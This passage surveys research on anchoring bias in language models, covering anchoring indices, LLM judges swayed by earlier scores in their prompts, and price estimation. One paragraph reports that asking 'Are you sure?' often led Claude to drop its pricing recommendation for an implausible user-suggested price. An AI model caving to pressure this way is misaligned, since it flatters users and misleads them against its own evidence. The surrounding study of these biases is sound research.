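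Certainty here is measured after the model has been given the question, so it is not the strength of an output prior in the usual sense. A high probability for one answer can reflect knowledge, a mistaken belief or a preference for a number, and the experiment does not distinguish them.

Part of the result also follows from arithmetic. An anchor that lowers the log-odds of an answer by 1 moves a probability of 50% to 27%, but one of 99% only to 97%. Strong opinions hid label preferences in the moral dilemmas for the same reason.

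The distance measure also counts changes away from the anchor. In the instruction-tuned models, only 50% to 64% of the changes after a low anchor were towards it, compared with 78% to 86% after a high one. For low anchors, the measure may therefore mostly reflect general instability. Another difficulty is comparing numbers of different token lengths. To deal with this, a later paper, *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), turned 100 estimation questions into multiple choice, so that each answer was a single letter, and varied the order of the options.

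The size of the effect differs widely between models. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) found that anchors usually pulled the probabilities towards them in six open models, but by very different amounts. Jhang measured the effect in newer models by dividing the logarithmic gap between a model's two estimates by the gap between the anchors:

index = [ln(estimate with high anchor) − ln(estimate with low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

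The index is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if the estimates move as far apart as the anchors. Jhang set the anchors at 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, and described them as the output of a random-number generator. Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95, so its estimate after the high anchor was typically more than twice its estimate after the low one. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had indices close to 0. GPT-6.1 Sol could often answer correctly without the anchors, so its result does not show how it would respond when uncertain. Asking for five estimates lowered Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised that of gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20.

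Jhang repeated the test with the same numbers described as coming from a "reliable reference source", because an anchor from a source that seems reliable might contain evidence, unlike one from a slot machine. According to Jhang, AnchorBench, a 2026 test by Borjigin and colleagues, similarly distinguishes plausible anchors from irrelevant ones. Jhang also cites *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) as finding that larger models and reasoning models are less susceptible to anchoring.

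### Earlier scores in a judge's prompt

Automated systems often use a language model to judge revised texts, and the prompt may still contain the score from the previous round. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* tested the effect of this earlier score with 192,000 calls to eight model judges, of which 185,271 gave usable scores. The judges rated 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, where 4 or more meant acceptance. In one condition, the prompt gave no history. In another, it described the text as a revision, gave the attempt number and included a randomly chosen earlier score below 4, which it presented as genuine.

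The history lowered the average score given by seven of the eight judges. The drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.41 for GPT-4.1 and 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.1 8B, the eighth judge, showed no clear effect. Acceptance fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14 for GPT-4.1.

Context that looks relevant can change a model's answer even when the model is highly certain without it. In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1 gave a probability of 0.926 to a score starting with 5 when it did not see the history. With the history, that probability fell to nearly zero, and the score started with 4 instead. This shift of at least 10 nats is far larger than the small disturbance in the arithmetic example above. The researchers chose this text because it showed a large effect, so it is not typical.

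Earlier scores of 1.0 and 3.9 had almost the same effect on this text, so the effect was also not ordinary anchoring. The word "revision" or the attempt number may have mattered more than the score. When GPT-4.1 judged a summary, however, its new score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier one. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the score from that of the other details, because the judges never saw the same history with an unrelated number.

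The researchers tested two prompt changes on that summary. The history lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.43 with the standard prompt, 0.46 with a warning to ignore earlier scores, and 0.63 with instructions to analyse each criterion separately. The warning stopped the new score from following the value of the old one, but the overall drop remained.

The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted commercial messages, which people had already labelled, into three categories. Adding a wrong earlier label to the prompt lowered the model's accuracy on 219 messages from 76.3% to 68.5%. When the prompt included the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label was there. For another 222 messages that an older classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% without seeing the old label and 11.3% when the prompt included it.

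### Prices, and the comparison that is missing

Anchors can also shift price estimates. *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI* asked models for price estimates 20 times with each of two anchors. GPT-4o's estimates moved by 13% of the distance between the anchors and GPT-4.5's by 6%. The other models gave the same answer in every run, regardless of the anchor. This fits the finding that concentrated answers are harder to move, although the underlying probabilities may have changed without changing the answers.

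Follow-up questions can sway a model more than an initial anchor. *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations* (2026) found that asking "Are you sure?" often led Claude to drop its recommendation and adopt the user's suggested price, even when that price was implausible. ChatGPT changed its recommendations more cautiously. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that anchors influenced models in simulated negotiations much as they influence people.

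These experiments measure how far a suggested price moves an answer, not whether the model favours certain prices before it sees a suggestion. No published study of clinical, price or salary estimates appears to also measure the same model's number preferences with a neutral probe. Such a study could ask a model to guess the salary for an unnamed job, then check whether the numbers it favours appear too often in its estimates for real jobs. It would need known salaries for comparison, because real salaries also cluster at round numbers.

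In the nearest available comparison, *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families for quantities such as the lengths of rivers, then asked which of two rivers was longer. The models often chose the river they had estimated to be shorter, even though following their estimates would have given more correct answers.

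The order of the two options affected the choice most. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model favoured. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on the order, the fame of each item and its association with words like "longest" predicted the choice better than the model's own numeric estimates. Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their estimates more, especially when those estimates were accurate. Reasoning step by step made the choices more consistent with the estimates at every model size.
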